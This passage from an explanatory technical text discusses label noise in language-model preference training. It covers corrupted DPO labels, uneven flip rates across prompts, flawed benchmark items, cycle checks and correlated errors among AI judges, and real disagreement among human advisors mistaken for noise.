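Label noise may weaken a model's preferences before it reverses them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports training a small model with DPO on 800 pairs, with up to 40% of the labels corrupted to favour answers in a particular position. The model's average margin on held-out pairs fell at every level of corruption, but the changes in its accuracy were within statistical uncertainty. Similarly, in the earlier calculation for standard DPO, the preference for A fell from 90% to 74%, so A was still preferred.

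A single flip rate rarely describes these errors well. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Suppose the flip rate ε is 0.05 on clear prompts and 0.35 on ambiguous ones, and a designer uses the average of 0.2 for both. If the true preference is 90% on every prompt, robust DPO's target will be 110% on the clear prompts and 70% on the ambiguous ones. The correction is too strong on the clear prompts and too weak on the ambiguous ones, where it is needed most.

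Test items can also be flawed. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found benchmark items where the answer marked correct satisfied a formal rule but served the prompt's intent less well than the rejected answer. Other items inherited mistakes from older datasets or had no stable best answer. These flaws would lower the score of an advisor who judged the items well.

### Labels from AI judges

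AI judges now supply many of the labels. According to *Voting with the Graph* (2025), choosing the better of two answers has become the standard format for AI feedback, and the developers of Kimi K2 and Nemotron 3 use it. The paper looks for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, as a sign of random error. If one answer in each pair is clearly better and each label is flipped independently with probability ε, a cycle appears with probability ε(1−ε), or 16% when ε is 0.2.

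That probability is the same for ε and 1−ε, so a judge who reversed every answer would produce no cycles. A judge who always preferred the longer answer would also produce none. A low rate of cycles therefore rules out a large amount of random error but not bias, and a high rate may partly reflect Xing's uneven attention.

Extra judges also add less when they share errors, as with the panel of nine described earlier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports stronger correlations among accurate models and among models from the same developer, though the panel of nine did not show the same-developer pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* estimates that its panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges, and only about 2.5 on the half of the calibration set where the judges agreed most. A developer who trains only on unanimous labels may therefore be selecting cases in which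 the judges share a mistake.

### Disagreement that is not error

All the flip models assume that each pair has one correct preference. Suppose 60 of 100 advisors want short answers, 40 want detailed ones, and they always choose accordingly. Standard training finds a mild preference for short answers, with an m of 0.41. A flip model with ε at 0.4 finds an absolute preference for short answers and treats the other 40% of labels as mistakes. If RE-PO were given only these comparisons and began to favour short answers, it would lower its estimate of the minority's reliability towards zero and train on the opposite of what they chose.

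*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes between noise, which comes from inattention, unclear instructions or other mistakes, and disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experience. It argues that researchers should record and study such disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that many disagreements in two datasets came from differences in taste, such as how to format an answer. Advisors also often disagreed about which of two refusals was better.

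The disagreement may also be between social groups. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, as evidence that preferences about AI answers are subjective and depend on context. It also cites work showing that majority voting can under-represent some groups. If one group supplies most of the labels, a reliability estimate based on agreement will tend to rate its members as the most accurate.

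Some labels may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that advisors must answer even when they have no view, and that developers lack tools to tell such answers from stable preferences. Asking the same person again would expose many of these answers, as well as careless slips, because the answers would often change. It would not distinguish firmly held values from misconceptions, since both would produce the same answer each time.

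The developer can distinguish an oversight from a preference by pointing out what the advisor may have missed, such as a false claim in the preferred answer, and asking again. An advisor who overlooked the claim will probably switch, but one who prefers detailed answers has no reason to. Records of how people read the answers could help the developer decide whom to ask, but *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no link in its data between reading less of an answer and disagreeing more with other advisors.
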